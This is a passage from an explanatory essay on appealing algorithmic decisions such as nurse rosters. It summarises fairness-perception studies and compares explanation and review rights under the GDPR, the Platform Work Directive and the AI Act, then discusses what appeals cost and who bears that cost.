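The idea would be more useful if a ward also took questions about the objective behind its rosters. A could ask what the fourth month's roster would be if past months counted, and would learn that A would work days. This shows that A's shift depends on a choice about whether to count past months, though it doesn't prove that they should count. A can then ask who made that choice.

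### What do people want from an appeal?

In 2019 the Australian government proposed ethical principles for AI that included contestability. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analyzed 65 public submissions that mentioned it or related ideas such as appeals. The contributors disagreed about what contestability is but agreed that it should protect individuals. They also thought that contesting an algorithm's decision requires the same processes as contesting a person's. Institutions would still have to decide basic matters, such as what people may contest.

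Most submissions came from universities and companies, which are more likely to run an appeals process than to need one. Lyons and colleagues list cost, time and not knowing one's rights as obstacles for individuals. They cite an earlier survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed a moderation decision. Many had received no instructions on how to appeal, and some complained of never getting a reply.

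*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how explanations, human oversight and appeals affect people's sense of fairness. The 267 participants read about Kim, an invented customer whose bank had used an algorithm to reject a loan application. The story had 24 versions. Some explained how much each fact about Kim had counted and what would have led to approval. In some, a bank employee checked decisions when the algorithm's confidence was low. Kim either had no appeal, could object and add information, or could ask for a new decision by a human.

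Explanations raised *informational fairness*, or how well people thought the bank had informed Kim. The chance to appeal raised *procedural fairness*, or how fair they thought the process was, and the two kinds of appeal were about equally effective. Procedural fairness was the stronger predictor of their overall rating. Human oversight showed no effect on procedural fairness, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that it had none. Yet 75 participants asked for more human involvement in their open comments. They may have wanted more than an employee who looks only at uncertain cases.

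Participants never learned whether Kim's appeal succeeded or whether the rejection was a mistake. The ratings rose because an appeal existed, so a hospital could make its rosters seem fairer by announcing an appeals process, even if appeals never changed anyone's shift.

Participants rated Kim's voice in the process higher when there was an appeal, but the ratings stayed negative. On a scale from −3 to 3, they were −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to object and −0.65 with a new human decision. One possible reason is that neither appeal offered to change the weights of the factors behind the decision, and a new decision-maker who applies the old weights may well reach the same result. In Yurrita and colleagues' pilot study, 28 of 58 people wanted to contest those factors and their weights.

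### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In the European Union, some people have a legal right to an explanation, and as of December 2026 three laws matter most. Article 22 of the oldest, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization may make such decisions if a contract requires them, if the person consents, or if a law allows them and provides safeguards. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

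The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and gave her a score that showed very good credit. The Vienna court hearing her case saw clear indications that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

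The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the organization must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A country may not rule out access to such information in advance.

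On a natural reading, the "principles actually applied" by an optimizer include the quantity it minimizes. But the case concerned one customer's credit score, so the Court of Justice did not have to consider a program that weighs one person's loss against another's. The Court tied the required explanation to the use of the person's own data. The ward might therefore meet this requirement by telling A that a night score above 11 would have kept A off nights. That explanation would be true, but it would not mention B's year-old score.

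An authority or court could look at B's score but would have to ask B whether it was still accurate. B has the right to inspect and correct the score. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not cover the roster. A manager who reviews and edits each draft could argue that the decision isn't solely automated, and a month of night shifts may not be significant enough for those rules to apply.

### Rights for drivers and couriers

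The Platform Work Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), avoids the first of these problems because it also covers decisions that an automated system only supports. It applies to companies that organize paid work through apps or websites, such as ride-hailing firms, and its rules on algorithms protect self-employed workers too. It would not normally cover a hospital that schedules its own staff.

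Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their automated decision-making systems and the relative importance of each, which covers the weights at least in outline. It is less certain that they must disclose the objective. The directive expressly requires platforms to state the aim of a system that monitors workers, but not of one that assigns their work. A platform could tell a driver sent to a quiet suburb that expected demand counts for more than distance without revealing that it maximizes total rides, which the driver would need to know.

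Workers can ask for an explanation of any such decision and discuss it with a contact person who has the training and authority to deal with it. They can also request a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also prevent similar decisions in future, including by changing the system if appropriate. These rights to explanation and review do not apply to workers who count as "business users" under another EU law.

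An objective can be misspecified without infringing anyone's rights. If a platform keeps sending the same driver to the suburb because that driver lives closest, the pattern may be unfair but legal. The platform would then owe the driver only a reasoned reply.

The European Parliament and Council gave workers' representatives a better chance to dispute the objective. Before introducing a system, platforms must give the representatives detailed information and consult them, and they must consult them again before changing it substantially. The representatives can bring in an expert, whom the platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country. At least every two years, platforms must also involve the representatives in evaluating the effects of automated decisions. Platforms must give workers a private way to contact one another, which would let drivers share their experience of the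 suburb.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put all this into national law. A driver's rights therefore depend on what their country has enacted.

### A right in force, with uncertain reach

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that others make with an AI system's help. According to the text in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, this right belongs to anyone significantly affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can demand an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article applies only where EU law does not already provide this right, according to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

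The right to an explanation in Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Shortly before, legislators had postponed the main rules on high-risk systems in areas such as employment and essential services until 2 December 2027. Those rules are in Chapter III of the act, while the right to an explanation is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that obligations the amendments did not address keep their original dates.

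The postponement still weakens it. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those that don't yet apply. An employer could argue that until December 2027 it has no such system to explain. Older systems may stay exempt for longer. Under the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), if a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules take effect, the act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. It is also debatable whether a conventional solver, which follows fixed rules and learns nothing, counts as AI under the act.

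| | Does the explanation reach the objective? | Does it reach the weights? | Can the person demand a review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably, as one of the principles applied | Perhaps in outline, but not necessarily the full formula | Yes, for fully automated decisions based on a contract or consent |
| Platform Work Directive | Not expressly | Yes, the relative importance of the main parameters | Yes, with a written reply within two weeks |
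| AI Act, Article 86 | Perhaps, as a main element of the decision | Not expressly | No, it grants only an explanation |

None of the three gives one worker the power to make an employer change a lawful objective.

### What contesting costs, and who pays

Many assignments are over before an appeal can be decided. A two-week appeal is quick for a legal process but takes up half of a monthly roster. If A works nights during the review, a justified complaint brings relief too late. If the ward suspends the assignment, someone else has to work those nights before anyone knows whether A was right. A ward can reduce the problem by publishing a draft roster several weeks ahead. An ambulance service can't delay a dispatch for an appeal, so patients and crews can contest only the policy or the record afterwards.

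Reviewers' time also costs money. In the example of a hospital with 1,000 assignments, people who got no explanation made 400 complaints, 20 of them about real errors. If each review takes an hour, the hospital spends 20 hours for every error it finds. With the explanation that only calmed people, it would spend 200 hours instead of 400, but still 20 hours per error. With the explanation that helped people recognize errors, it would spend about seven hours per error.

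People can also use what they learn to cheat, as A could by overstating the burden of nights. Huang and Grote warn that people who are already privileged are better placed to do this, which can deepen inequality over time. The ward could ask for evidence before changing a score, but an honest nurse might then have to disclose an illness.

In a shared plan, a successful appeal can also harm people who took no part in it. The ward always needs a nurse on nights, so excusing one nurse means assigning another, whereas a bank can reverse a wrong refusal without refusing someone else. Suppose the ward settles disputes by excusing anyone who objects. A objects to nights, B objects in advance to replacing A, and C says nothing. The best remaining roster puts A on evenings, B on days and C on nights, which raises the total burden from 10 to 16. A's burden falls by 2 and C's rises by 8, and C will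 get nights every month until C objects too.

C's silence doesn't show that C minds less. C may be new, on a temporary contract or unsure of the rules, and the obstacles Lyons and colleagues describe are harder for some people than for others.

The ward can avoid this by correcting the fault and solving the whole problem again, rather than giving the person who complained a better shift. If A's complaint reveals that B's score is out of date, the ward should check every score of the same age, including those of nurses who have not complained. If the complaint is about the objective, all the nurses should have a say, because a new objective changes everyone's shifts. B should also hear about a proposed correction before it takes effect, because otherwise a month of nights on the next roster will look like a mistake.
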